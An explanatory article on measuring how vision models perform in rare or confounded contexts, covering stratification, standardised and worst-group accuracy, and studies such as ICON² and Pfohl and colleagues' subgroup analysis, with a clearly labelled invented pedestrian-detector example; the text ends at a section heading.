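# Estimating how vision models perform in rare contexts

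## What a rare context is and why average accuracy hides it

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as which objects it contains, where a pedestrian stands, or whether a chest X-ray shows a disease. Developers usually evaluate a model on a test set, a collection of images that were not used in its training and that people have labelled with the right answers. They report the share of images the model got right. That share is an average, so each circumstance counts in proportion to the number of test images that show it. A circumstance that makes up 1% of the test set can lower the average by at most one percentage point, even if the model fails on every one of those images.

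Context means the circumstances in which an object appears in an image, such as the weather, the background, nearby objects, the camera, or, in medicine, the patient's history. A context is rare when few images have it, but its rarity can vary a lot depending on whether one counts the images in the training set, the test set, or the images the model will be used on.

Context often helps to identify an object. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives the example of a dog that one can identify only because its owners are in the picture. Context can also mislead, as in the paper's example of a cheetah standing in fresh snow in South Africa, where the background suggests a snow leopard. Relying on context can therefore raise a model's accuracy on typical images while lowering it on unusual ones.

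### The skateboard without a skater

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, trained an ordinary image classifier on COCO-Stuff, a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the work with their own code and counted 2,473 skateboards with a person in the training images and 38 without. Singh and colleagues' classifier had an average precision for skateboards of 91.3 out of 100 in pictures with a person and 14.8 in pictures without one. For the 20 object classes whose recognition depended most on the things they usually appear with, the means were 66.2 with those things present and 24.5 without them. Kim and colleagues got 65.0 and 23.9.

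A single score for skateboards would have barely shown this, because only 24 of the 1,092 test images with a skateboard (about 2%) have no person in them.

Some of the fall from 91.3 to 14.8, though, comes from the scarcity of real cases alone. Average precision measures ranking. The classifier sorts all the test images by how strongly they resemble "skateboard", and the score is high when the images that really have one come out on top. Both scores involve the same 39,412 images with no skateboard. Suppose 24 of those rank among the real skateboards. With 1,068 real ones, 98% of the selection is correct, but with only 24 real ones, the figure is 50%. The same false alarms therefore lower the score far more when real cases are few.

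False alarms are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Singh and colleagues also compared the average probability that the classifier assigned to "skateboard" in pictures of skateboards with and without a person, which leaves false alarms out. It was 7.36 times as high with a person. Kim and colleagues found a ratio of 3.41 with their own classifier. Both teams computed the ratio on a fifth of the training images, which would have held about eight skateboards without a person, so the ratios indicate the direction of the difference but are poor estimates of its size.

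The gap may also reflect differences other than the missing person. Singh and colleagues point out that pictures of skateboards with riders share similar viewpoints, while those of skateboards alone vary more. They also list poor lighting and very small objects among the common reasons for failure. Viewpoint may therefore be a confounder, a condition that goes along with the context in the data and also affects how well the model does. To measure the effect of the missing person alone, one would compare skateboards seen from the same angle, some with a person and some without.

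A stratum is a group of test images that share the same values of the confounders, such as all the images of skateboards seen from the side in good light. A cell is one combination of context and stratum, such as a skateboard seen from the side in good light with nobody near it.

The caution about causes applies to newer models too. The CounterAnimals benchmark sorts animal photographs into easy and hard backgrounds according to how well CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, does on them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that most of the failures were confusions between similar classes. Accuracy against unusual backgrounds was indeed low, but that did not establish that the backgrounds caused the errors.

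Comparing cells works only if there are images in them. Statisticians who estimate causes and effects call this requirement overlap, or positivity. In a medical study, as *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) sets it out, the condition is

$$0 < e(x) < 1,$$

where $e(x)$ is the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives the treatment. If every patient over 80 gets the new drug, the study has no untreated patients over 80 to compare them with. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) gives the reason for insisting on it: without counterparts in the other group there is no reliable way to infer how those patients would have fared there.

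For a vision model, images take the place of patients and the context takes the place of the treatment. Each context must then occur with non-zero probability in every stratum for which one wants an answer. This quickly becomes demanding. Dividing the 24 lone skateboards by four viewpoints and two levels of light gives eight cells with an average of three images each, and one or two cells may well be empty. An empty cell may be a chance gap, which a larger sample would fill, or a structural gap, where the combination cannot occur in the population.

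### Coverage in training and coverage in testing

A vision model is more likely to fail in a context that its training data barely covers. Those failures are hard to measure if the test data has few images of that context. People easily confuse these two problems because the training and test images often come from the same collection.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training data fairly directly. They kept the number of training images fixed for each of their 20 classes and varied the share that showed the object without the things that usually appear with it. The standard classifier did poorly on such images when the share was low and improved as the share rose.

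Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They counted how often pairs of words occur together in the captions of LAION-400M, the 400 million image-caption pairs behind the CLIP models they tested. A pair can be rare merely because one of its words is rare, so they used pointwise mutual information,

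$$\mathrm{pmi}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)},$$

which is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as they would if they were independent, and negative when they meet less often than that. Then they had an image generator produce pictures for 200,000 pairs across the whole range. CLIP named the main object correctly 14 percentage points less often for the most unusual 5% of pairs than for the most usual 5%, and accuracy tracked the pairing closely (a correlation of 0.97). Larger models barely helped: the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest.

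Qu and Xie judged the generated images of odd pairings realistic. They also pasted small pictures of a second object into real photographs, and the gap was still 10 points, so badly generated images probably don't explain it. Even a common object is therefore harder for the model to recognize when it appears with something it was rarely paired with in the training data.

A model can also make the opposite error and report an absent object because its usual surroundings are present. Singh and colleagues worried that classifiers would report a refrigerator in any kitchen. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images in words and found false reports in 56 to 65% of test cases before any correction. The researchers designed those cases to provoke the error, so the rate does not show how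 often it occurs in ordinary photographs. Janouskova and colleagues hold that vision-language models rely on backgrounds less than older classifiers do, but these models evidently still rely on them a good deal.

Once a model is trained and fixed, its accuracy in a cell depends only on the model and on what images in that cell look like. The training data helped determine that accuracy, but estimating it requires test images from the cell, not the training data. The overlap needed for estimation is therefore overlap in the test data.

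*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) estimates how well a model would read X-rays if a patient's history gave no clue to the diagnosis. The method reweights the results on the existing evaluation set, using the overall frequency of the disease divided by its probability given the history. This ratio doesn't involve the model's training set. But if no patients with some kind of history have the disease in the evaluated population, the probability is zero and the ratio is undefined.

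Three situations follow, and they call for different responses. A context may be rare in training but well covered in the test set, so that failure is likely and easy to measure. It may be rare in both, or absent from both. (A context can also be common in training and missing from the test set. The model may be perfectly good there, but no one can show it.)

#### Rare in training, well covered in the test set

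*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) created this situation on purpose for segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. It used two datasets. Waterbirds-Seg has land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, and COCO-CD has cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. The COCO-CD photographs were already unbalanced. Of the cat pictures, 71% were clearly indoors and 4.8% clearly outdoors, while 5.2% of the dog pictures were clearly indoors and 88% clearly outdoors.

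They made two training sets from each dataset, equal in size to within a couple of images. In one, 95% of the images had the usual pairing of animal and setting, an association of 0.95. In the other, the association was 0.5, which amounts to none. Both conditions used the same test images, with equal numbers in all four groups.

| Images in each group | Usual pairing | Unusual pairing |
|---|---:|---:|
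| Waterbirds-Seg, training at 0.95 | 1,167 | 62 |
| Waterbirds-Seg, training at 0.5 | 615 | 615 |
| Waterbirds-Seg, test | 642 | 642 |
| COCO-CD, training at 0.95 | 792 | 42 |
| COCO-CD, training at 0.5 | 417 | 417 |
| COCO-CD, test | 125 | 125 |

Of the 500 test images in COCO-CD, 125 show a cat outdoors, which is enough to measure how well a model performs on such images. If the test set had the same proportions as the skewed training set, only about 12 images would show a cat outdoors.

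The experiment covered two network designs, each trained with four methods. After training at 0.95, every combination did better on the usual pairings than on the unusual ones in both datasets. Performance was measured by intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either covers. The gaps were much smaller after balanced training. The test images were the same, so the training data must account for the difference.

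Achara and colleagues plot those gaps for each group in a bar chart, but the error rates they give as numbers pool all four groups. On Waterbirds-Seg, the eight models with balanced training labeled 3.6–6.1% of bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird. With skewed training, the range was 10.0–12.6%. The share of bird pixels labeled as background rose much less, from 2.2–3.7% to 2.7–4.5%, so the models still found the bird but more often misidentified it.

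Even these figures are averages over common and rare pairings. In one setting, the rate of wrong-bird pixels rose from 5.7% to 12.6%. If the rate for common pairings had stayed at 5.7%, the rate for rare ones would have had to reach about 19.5% to produce that average, assuming the birds take up about as much of the picture in each group.

The results are less consistent on COCO-CD, where the pooled rate of cat-dog swaps rose in six of the eight settings and fell in two. The larger fall, from 14.9% to 11.1%, was relative to an unusually poor balanced model, which classified 70% of the animal pixels correctly, compared with 81 to 83% for the other three methods on that network. The pooled rate can also fall while the gap between the groups widens, so the two exceptions are weak evidence against the pattern, but they do suggest that its size varies with the training method and the data.

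Achara and colleagues also tried replacing the background with a uniform fill at test time. Skewed training still tended to produce more swaps, most clearly on Waterbirds-Seg. It had therefore also made the models worse at recognizing the animal itself, as well as letting the background mislead them.

#### Rare in both, or absent from both

Skateboards without a person are rare in both sets, with only 38 training images and 24 test images. For skis, the numbers are 29 and 9. With nine test images, one more success or failure changes the success rate by 11 points. Singh and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing on UnRel, a set of 1,071 images of objects in odd places, but only three of their 20 classes appear in it.

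When a context is absent from both the training and test sets, developers have no results from it to average. If a detector's developers have never filmed a sandstorm, its detection rate in sandstorms could be 90% or 10% and the test results would be the same. Any figure the developers gave would come from an assumption about how sandstorms resemble something they did film.

### A pedestrian detector in snow

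Suppose a company tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian, and counts how often the detector finds the person. The figures in this example are invented.

| Cell | Test images | Pedestrians detected | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear, day | 7,000 | 6,650 | 95% |
| Clear, night | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Snow, day | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Snow, night | 900 | 630 | 70% |
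| All clear | 9,000 | 8,250 | 91.7% |
| All snow | 1,000 | 720 | 72.0% |
| All images | 10,000 | 8,970 | 89.7% |

The detector's performance in daytime snow barely affects its overall rate of 89.7%. If it missed every pedestrian in those conditions, the overall rate would drop only to 88.8%. If it also found 90 more people on clear days, the rate would return to 89.7%, making the two detectors indistinguishable by that number.

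Splitting the results by weather is more informative than a single average, but someone must first suspect that snow matters. When no one does, methods such as *SPELUNKA* (2026) look for unanticipated associations. The detector's accuracy is 91.7% in clear weather and 72.0% in snow. This 19.7-point gap overstates the effect of snow, because the difference is only 5 points by day and 10 points at night.

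The explanation is darkness. The company filmed 90% of its snow images at night but only 22% of its clear-weather ones, and the detector does worse at night, by 15 points in clear weather and 20 points in snow. The raw gap therefore combines the effects of snow and darkness. Snow is the context, time of day is the confounder, day and night are the strata, and the first four rows of the table are the cells. Every cell contains images, so a fair comparison is possible, though the cell for snow by day has only 100.

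A fair comparison uses the same proportions of day and night for both kinds of weather. These proportions, called the target mix, are the shares of the strata in the population being estimated. In the example, the target mix is 71% day and 29% night, as in the whole test set. With this mix, the detection rate in snow is 84.2% instead of 72%.

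## Deciding which performance figure to estimate

The detection rates of 72% and 84.2% for snow are both correct, but they measure different things. Two other figures are easily confused with them: accuracy in a population where label and context are independent, and accuracy in the worst cell. All four are useful, but a developer can badly mislead a customer by reporting one when the customer needs another.

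### Raw accuracy

Raw accuracy in a context $c$ is the share of that context's test images that the model gets right. Split by stratum $s$, it is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid c)=\sum_s P(\text{correct}\mid c,s)\,P(s\mid c),$$

where $P(s\mid c)$ is the share of the context's own images that fall in stratum $s$. For snow, this gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

Raw accuracy estimates how often the model will be right for users who meet the context in the same mix of conditions as the test set. The 72% figure might be roughly accurate for a firm that clears snow mainly at night, but it would not be for a delivery company that drives by day.

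The formula also shows that raw accuracy can change while the model stays the same. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) give an example in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*. They had MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, sort patches of bowel tissue into nine types. One test sample was balanced, with 200 patches of each type (1,800 in total), although some types were much more common than others in the full collection. They measured the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly the model's accuracy averaged over every possible cutoff for setting aside its least confident answers. With one prompt, the area was 0.1828 on the balanced sample and 0.3184 on the remaining 4,921 patches. The balanced sample contained a larger share of the tissue types on which that prompt failed.

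The mix of labels even reversed one of the conclusions. Asking for the three most likely types, rather than a single answer with a confidence, seemed to raise accuracy by about 4.9 points on a balanced sample. On the full collection the sample came from, it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two areas was 0.10 to 0.17. That interval is probably too narrow because it treats patches from the same patient as independent, but the difference is still large. The same arithmetic applies to a mix of weather or light.

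### Standardised accuracy

Standardised accuracy replaces the context's own mix with a target mix $q(s)$. One can write it as the result of an intervention:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid do(C=c))=\sum_s P(\text{correct}\mid c,s)\,q(s).$$

The notation $do(C=c)$ means setting the context to $c$, rather than selecting the images where it happened to be $c$. For the detector, the figure to estimate is what the detection rate would be if it snowed on every occasion in the target population, with day and night in their usual shares.

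*Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) derives this sum, which it calls the backdoor adjustment, in three steps. In terms of the detector, they are:

1. Making it snow leaves the shares of day and night unchanged.
2. Within day or night, the detector does as well in the snow we set as in the snow we observed.
3. Because we set the weather regardless of the time of day, the two are no longer associated, and each stratum counts with its share in the population.

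Raw accuracy lacks the third property. Darkness is a confounder that opens what *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) calls a "back-door path" between context and outcome. Darkness and snow are linked in the test set because of when the company sent out its cars, not because nightfall causes snow, but the link still distorts the comparison.

With the example's target mix, standardised accuracy is about 90.7% in clear weather and 84.2% in snow. This 6.5-point gap is about a third of the raw gap, and it helps someone decide whether snow itself justifies a new sensor or more training data. The figures depend on the target mix chosen. For a delivery company that drives 90% of the time by day, standardised accuracy in snow would be 88%.

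### Accuracy when label and context are independent

All 10,000 images in the example show a pedestrian, so the right answer is always the same. Suppose the company adds 10,000 images of empty roads, 4,000 of them in snow, and the detector correctly reports no pedestrian in 95% of the added snow images and 98% of the added clear ones. In the combined set, 20% of the snow images and 60% of the clear ones show a pedestrian. A program that reported an empty road whenever it detected snow would be right in 80% of the snow images without checking for pedestrians.

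To remove that advantage, one can estimate accuracy in a population where each label $y$ is equally common in every context:

$$\sum_c P(c)\sum_y P(y)\,P(\text{correct}\mid y,c).$$

The inner sum is the figure for a single context. Half of all the images show a pedestrian, so the figure for snow is 0.5 × 72% + 0.5 × 95% = 83.5%, whereas raw accuracy on the enlarged set of snow images is 90.4%. The figure for the program that always reports an empty road in snow would fall to 50%.

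Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, call this the unconfounded distribution. They used it for training and proved that suitably weighted errors from the original data give an unbiased estimate of the error under this distribution, provided that every pairing of label and context occurs. They also showed that if a model relies only on features that the label itself produces, its expected error doesn't depend on how strongly label and context are associated, as long as the overall label frequencies stay the same. A developer who suspects that a model uses the background as a clue would therefore want to compare this figure with the raw one.

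However, a difference between the two doesn't prove that the model takes a shortcut. Makar and colleagues assume that the image always contains enough information to recover those features, but heavy snow can hide a person. Making label and context independent also doesn't correct for darkness, because 90% of the pedestrians in snow still appear in images taken at night. To correct for both the label and darkness, one would have to divide the images by label and time of day together.

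### Accuracy in the worst cell

The worst-cell figure is the lowest accuracy in any cell:

$$\min_{c,s} P(\text{correct}\mid c,s).$$

In the original example, the lowest cell accuracy is 70%, for snow at night. The model's accuracy on any mix of the four cells is a weighted average of the cell accuracies, so it can't fall below 70% as long as the images within each cell stay like those in the test. This figure is therefore useful to a regulator, or to anyone else who has to set a minimum without knowing where the model will be used.

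Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made worst-group accuracy a prominent measure. They grouped images by label and a misleading attribute, then measured accuracy on the group with the highest error. In Waterbirds, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. A standard network's accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. For hair color in celebrity photographs, accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

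These are old networks, but one comparison from the paper is still the best argument I know of for reporting the worst cell separately.

The researchers trained two networks and stopped both early. One used the standard method, and the other used a method that concentrates on whichever group the network currently does worst on. Their average accuracy was nearly equal, at 93.8% and 93.2%, but in the worst group the standard network got 6.7% right and the other got 86.0%.

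The figure for the worst cell is also the one most affected by chance. If a detector truly found 80% of pedestrians in each of four cells, and each cell had 100 images, the lowest of the four results would be about 76% on average. With more cells, it would be even lower. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built *meval*, a toolbox for such comparisons in medical imaging. They call for estimates of uncertainty, corrections for the number of comparisons, and metrics that remain comparable between groups with different sizes and base rates.

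### What the intervention requires of the images

The sum for standardised accuracy is easy to compute. Reading the result as the effect of setting the context takes three assumptions.

**The context is well defined.** "Snow" covers both falling snow, which hides and blurs people, and snow on the ground, which brightens the background. Suppose 80 of the 100 daytime snow images show only snow on the ground, with a detection rate of 95%, and 20 show falling snow, with a rate of 70%. The overall rate is then the 90% in the table. In a place where half the snowy days have falling snow, the daytime rate would be 82.5%. The company should either separate the two kinds or state which mixture its figure describes.

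**No unmeasured confounder remains.** Within day and within night, the snow and clear images must be alike in everything that affects detection, except what the snow itself changes. If the company filmed snow with an older camera, the 6.5-point gap includes the camera's effect, and no one could tell from the table. The assumption matters less if the goal is only to predict performance. If the same older camera will be used every winter, the forecast may be accurate even though it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to snow.

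**There is overlap.** The example meets this condition because it includes snow both by day and by night. But the 100 daytime images carry 71% of the weight in the standardised figure for snow, so an estimate can depend on very little data even when there is overlap. *Counterfactual Learning with Multioutput Deep Kernels* (2022) lists overlap and the absence of open back-door paths as the conditions under which the result of an intervention can be identified from data.

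### Adjusting for a consequence of the context

Adjusting for every condition that affects detection is a mistake when the context causes some of those conditions. Snow sticks to coats and fills the air, which makes pedestrians harder to see. Occlusion is then a mediator, one of the ways snow reduces detection, so adjusting for it removes part of snow's effect.

Suppose that by day something partly hides 700 of the 7,000 pedestrians in clear weather and 35 of the 100 in snow. The detector finds about 77% of the partly hidden people and 97% of the others, whatever the weather. This gives the overall daytime rates of 95% in clear weather and 90% in snow. If the company compares the two weather conditions separately for partly hidden people and for the others, the difference disappears and snow seems to have no effect, even though the detector misses a larger share of all pedestrians when it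 snows.

*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) gives the same warning about training image classifiers, where wrongly treating a mediator as a confounder removes part of the effect one wanted to keep. The adjusted comparison doesn't measure the total effect of snow, but it can still be useful to an engineer because it suggests that more training images of partly hidden people might help more than images of snow as such.

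Occlusion can also be a confounder. If the company happened to film in snow mainly on crowded streets, the crowds would hide people for reasons unrelated to the weather, and adjusting for crowding would be right. The label "occluded" doesn't record why a person is hidden, so deciding whether to adjust requires knowing how the images came about.

### Whether an ideal model would perform equally

A performance gap in a fair comparison does not necessarily mean that the model has a defect. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined whether such a gap indicates a defect when the comparison is between subgroups of people, such as those defined by race or gender. They asked when an optimal predictor, one that gives the exact probability of the label given its inputs, would perform equally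 well in every subgroup.

Their answer depends on what causes what. They drew causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, for six ways subgroups can differ. In three, the features influence the label, as a person's occupation influences income. In the other three, the label influences the features, as a disease influences an X-ray. The last column of the table shows what one must hold equal across subgroups for an optimal predictor to perform equally well on each, if it is not given the subgroup.

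| Setting | Direction | What differs between subgroups | Enough to hold equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features to label | How common the features are | Features, or the predictor's score |
| Outcome shift | Features to label | How the label depends on the features | None of features, label or score |
| Complex shift | Features to label | Both of these | None of the three |
| Label shift | Label to features | How common the label is | Label |
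| Presentation shift | Label to features | How the label shows in the features | None of the three |
| Complex shift | Label to features | Both of these | None of the three |

Without such control, an optimal predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally across subgroups in any of the six settings. If the optimal predictor also takes the subgroup as an input, controlling for its score is enough to guarantee equal performance in every setting, because a given score then corresponds to the same probability in every subgroup.

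One of the datasets that Pfohl and colleagues simulated shows why. It has two subgroups of equal size, with positive labels for half of the first and a tenth of the second. In both subgroups, a single measurement averages 1 in positive cases and −1 in negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. These settings imply that the best predictor using only the measurement is right 82.0% of the time in the first subgroup and 90.2% in the second. It correctly classifies 71.8% of positive cases and 92.3% of negative ones in both subgroups, so the accuracy gap comes entirely from the difference in how common positives are.

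Telling the predictor which subgroup a case belongs to raises its accuracy to 84.1% in the first subgroup and 93.0% in the second. But it now detects 84.1% of positive cases in the first subgroup and only 46.1% in the second, where positives are rare enough that it needs stronger evidence to report one. The most accurate model is therefore less equal across subgroups than before on positive cases, which may matter most.

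A pedestrian detector probably belongs in the last row of the table. People are rarer on snowy roads and look different there. Neither fact alone would explain the gap, and even an ideal detector would miss someone the snow hides completely.

#### Controlled evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose to compare a subgroup's performance with that of the whole population, after reweighting the population to match the subgroup on a chosen control variable. With strata as the control variable and accuracy as the measure, this amounts to

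$$T_c=P(\text{correct}\mid c)-\sum_s P(\text{correct}\mid s)\,P(s\mid c).$$

In the original example, the detector finds 94.9% of all pedestrians by day and 76.9% by night. Weighting those rates by the snow images' mix of 10% day and 90% night gives 78.7%. The actual rate in snow is 72.0%, so $T_c$ is −6.7 points. The snow rate is 17.7 points below the overall rate of 89.7%, and darkness accounts for 11.0 of those points.

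This reweights the population to match snow's mix, whereas standardised accuracy reweights snow to match the population's. The result is more stable because it no longer depends mostly on the 100 daytime snow images, but it describes snow only as the company filmed it. $T_c$ also understates the contrast with clear weather because the population includes the snow images, which make up 900 of the 2,900 night images. Pfohl and colleagues also discuss other weightings, including one restricted to a population that both groups share.

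A value near zero does not show that the model performs as well as it could. A detector that never learned to recognize people in the dark would fail on most snow images, but controlling for darkness would remove the shortfall because the detector fails just as badly on clear nights. The control would explain the gap without showing that it was unavoidable. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under covariate shift, a poor model that ignores the subgroup passes the test as easily as an optimal one. They recommend using controlled results alongside the ordinary ones for each subgroup.

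#### The experiments

For each simulated setting, decision-tree models were trained on 50,000 cases and tested on 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. For models that did not receive the subgroup as an input, controlling for the features removed the differences in average loss only under covariate shift, or when the features almost identified the subgroup. Controlling for the label removed the differences only under label shift.

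The next experiments used California census records, for which nobody knows the true causal graph. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using data on about 950,000 people in six racial and ethnic groups. The share earning that much ranged from 20.0% to 50.4% across groups. The other task was to predict enrollment in public health insurance for about 729,000 people, with enrollment ranging from 28.6% to 50.7%. Differences in the features explained much of the performance gap for income but generally not for insurance. In the insurance task, adding a person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group.

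None of these experiments involved images. A photograph usually shows whether it is snowing, so the model receives this information even without a weather label. This also prevents us from controlling for the whole image, since no clear-weather photograph matches a snowy one in every pixel. We can control only for a few conditions, such as darkness, that occur in both.

### Images chosen for their content

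So far, we have assumed that the images in each cell represent all occasions of that kind. Suppose instead that the company filmed 1,100 pedestrians in snow at night, and its labelers threw out 200 images because they couldn't make out the person. If the detector had found 20 of those 200, its true rate in the cell would be 59%, not 70%, and standardised accuracy in snow would fall from 84.2% to 81.0%. Reweighting day and night cannot correct this error, because the missing images differ from the remaining ones in the same cell.

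The
selection of common-context images can also distort a comparison. A company might keep every snow image but keep clear-weather images only when the driver braked hard. The clear-weather set would then be unusually difficult, and snow might seem not to reduce the model's performance.

Pfohl and colleagues worked out when an optimal model that takes the subgroup as an input and is fitted to selected data still gives correct probabilities in the full population. It does if selection depends only on the features or the subgroup, though its average performance may still change. If selection depends on the label, the probabilities are wrong. If selection depends on the label together with the features or the subgroup, the same score can also correspond to different true probabilities in different subgroups.

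They simulated the last case by keeping 80% of negative cases in both subgroups, but 50% of positive cases in one subgroup and 25% in the other. When they tested the resulting models on an unselected population, the errors in the probabilities followed the predicted pattern. A company that has already deleted its hardest images can't run this test unless it kept a record of what it removed and why.

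## Choosing the confounders and building the strata

In the snow example, time of day is the only confounder. A real set of driving images would differ between snow and clear weather in many more ways, such as the city, the camera, the distance of the pedestrians and the crowding of the streets. Adjusting for everything would leave almost no images in each stratum, so someone has to choose. One way of choosing has four steps:

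1. List the conditions that affect the model's performance.
2. Keep those that are more or less common in the context than elsewhere.
3. Drop those that the context causes, as snow causes some occlusion.
4. Decide how finely to divide the conditions that remain.

Earlier work on the same kind of model is a good place to start when choosing confounders. For object detectors, *ICON²* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) lists small objects, occlusion, crowds, poor light, bad weather, low contrast, scene layout and unusual proportions. Several of these take no extra work to record. The labeler's box around an object already gives its size and proportions, and the image file often gives the time the picture was taken.

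The second step is multiplication. Darkness lowers the detector's performance by 15 points in clear weather, and night images are 68 percentage points more common in snow, so darkness accounts for about 10 points of the raw 19.7-point gap. A condition with the same effect that was only 2 percentage points more common in snow would account for 0.3 points, and the company could ignore it. It could also ignore a condition that differs greatly between the two kinds of weather but doesn't affect detection, such as the registration numbers of the cars that did the filming.

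### How finely to divide

If the company keeps five conditions and divides each into four values, it gets 4⁵ = 1,024 strata, with an average of about ten of the 10,000 images in each. Only 1,000 of the images show snow, about one per stratum. Even if each snow image were equally likely to land in any stratum, more than a third of the strata would have none. Real images cluster in the common combinations, so even more strata would have no snow images.

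Empty cells are a bigger problem than small ones because they have no detection rate to include in the average. A rate based on ten images has a standard error of 9.5 points if the true rate is 90%, but averaging many such cells partly cancels their errors.

Dividing too coarsely is also a problem, because images in the same stratum can still differ in the condition it was meant to hold fixed. Suppose that "night" in the example covers both dusk and full darkness, and that the detector finds 90% of pedestrians at dusk and 70% in full darkness, whatever the weather. If the company filmed half of its clear night images at dusk and all of its snowy ones in full darkness, the rates would be 80% and 70%, as in the table. Snow would then account for none of the 10-point gap at night. Splitting night into dusk and full darkness would reveal this, but the cell for snow at dusk would be empty.

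There is no correct number of strata, but it helps to divide the condition with the largest product in the second step most finely. Values between which the model's performance barely changes can share a stratum. The company can then repeat the calculation with a finer division of the main confounder. If the standardised accuracy changes by several points, the coarser strata were probably still mixing unlike images, although small cells can also cause such changes. It is best to choose the strata before looking at the result for snow, because otherwise it is easy to keep trying divisions until one gives a favourable result.

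### Income areas in New York

Sudhakar and colleagues designed ICON² ("Identify and Control for Confounders") to investigate why a detector does better in some neighborhoods than in others. They took New York City images from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, and used GPS coordinates to look up the median income where each was taken. They then formed three equal-sized groups for low, middle and high income. The context is the area's income level, and the candidate confounders are object size, occlusion, time of day, weather and type of scene.

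The measure is average precision, which falls when real objects are scarce, as it did for the skateboards. To avoid this, Sudhakar and colleagues calculated precision as if every group had the same number of real objects:

$$P=\frac{R\,N}{R\,N+F},$$

where $R$ is the share of real objects found, $F$ the number of false alarms, and $N$ the average number of real objects per group.

The detector, a Faster R-CNN, scored 48.7 for cars in low-income areas, 49.6 in middle-income areas and 53.2 in high-income areas. Its scores for pedestrians fell as income rose, from 38.6 to 37.3 to 29.7. The standard deviation of the three scores, called the spread below, was 2.38 for cars and 4.80 for pedestrians.

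**Predicting each area's score.** For every candidate $E$ and income area $a$, ICON² computes

$$\mathrm{ProxyAP}_a^E=\sum_{e\in E}P(e\mid a)\,AP_e.$$

Here $AP_e$ is the detector's average precision on all objects with the value $e$, such as all small cars, and $P(e\mid a)$ is the share of the area's objects with that value. ProxyAP is therefore roughly the expected score if areas differed only in their mix of sizes. The same calculation gave 78.7% for snow in the controlled evaluation of the snow example. For clear weather it gives 90.9%, so time of day alone predicts a gap of 12.2 points.

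**Ranking the candidates.** A candidate ranks high if its ProxyAP varies a lot from area to area. This happens only when the condition affects the detector and the areas differ in that condition, so the ranking automates the multiplication in the second step above.

**Comparing within values.** Finally, ICON² compares the income areas on small cars only, then on larger ones, and averages the two spreads. If the average is well below the original spread, car size probably explains part of the difference. In the snow example, the gaps of 5 points by day and 10 by night average 7.5, compared with the original 19.7.

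| Controlled for | Cars: spread of ProxyAP | Cars: remaining spread | Pedestrians: spread of ProxyAP | Pedestrians: remaining spread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | – | 2.38 | – | 4.80 |
| Size | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 5.89 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 2.24 | 1.27 | 4.45 |
| Time of day | 0.23 | 2.38 | 0.01 | 5.42 |
| Scene | 0.20 | 2.17 | 0.02 | 4.85 |
| Weather | 0.00 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 4.59 |

Controlling for size halved the spread for cars and reduced it from 1.90 to 1.02 for trucks. Images from low-income areas had a larger share of small cars, and the detector does badly on small objects. A developer who saw only the raw scores might collect more images from poor neighborhoods, but improving the detector's accuracy on small objects would probably help more.

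The pedestrian results are much less satisfying. Occlusion ranked first, but controlling for it removed only 7% of the spread, and controlling for size raised the spread to 5.89. The rise could be real if the lowest-scoring area also had the easiest mix of sizes, because controlling for size would remove that advantage. But the ProxyAP spread for size was only 0.21, which seems too small to explain a rise of 1.09. Other possible causes are noise in the smaller groups and the average giving every size class the same weight, however few pedestrians it contains.

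The final average also does not show the direction of an effect. If snow lowered detection by 5 points by day and raised it by 5 points at night, the average spread would be the same as if it lowered detection by 5 points at both times. The method is therefore better suited to finding likely confounders than to estimating the gap that remains once they are held fixed. Standardised accuracy can be used to estimate that gap.

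Sudhakar and colleagues name several limits of ICON². It considers one condition at a time, so if cars in some areas are both smaller and more often in the dark, controlling for size does not remove the effect of darkness. BDD100K had too few objects in the combinations of conditions to control for several at once. The method also needs labels for every condition it considers. The results are correlations, so they do not establish that size or occlusion causes the difference between areas.

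### Controlling for more than one condition

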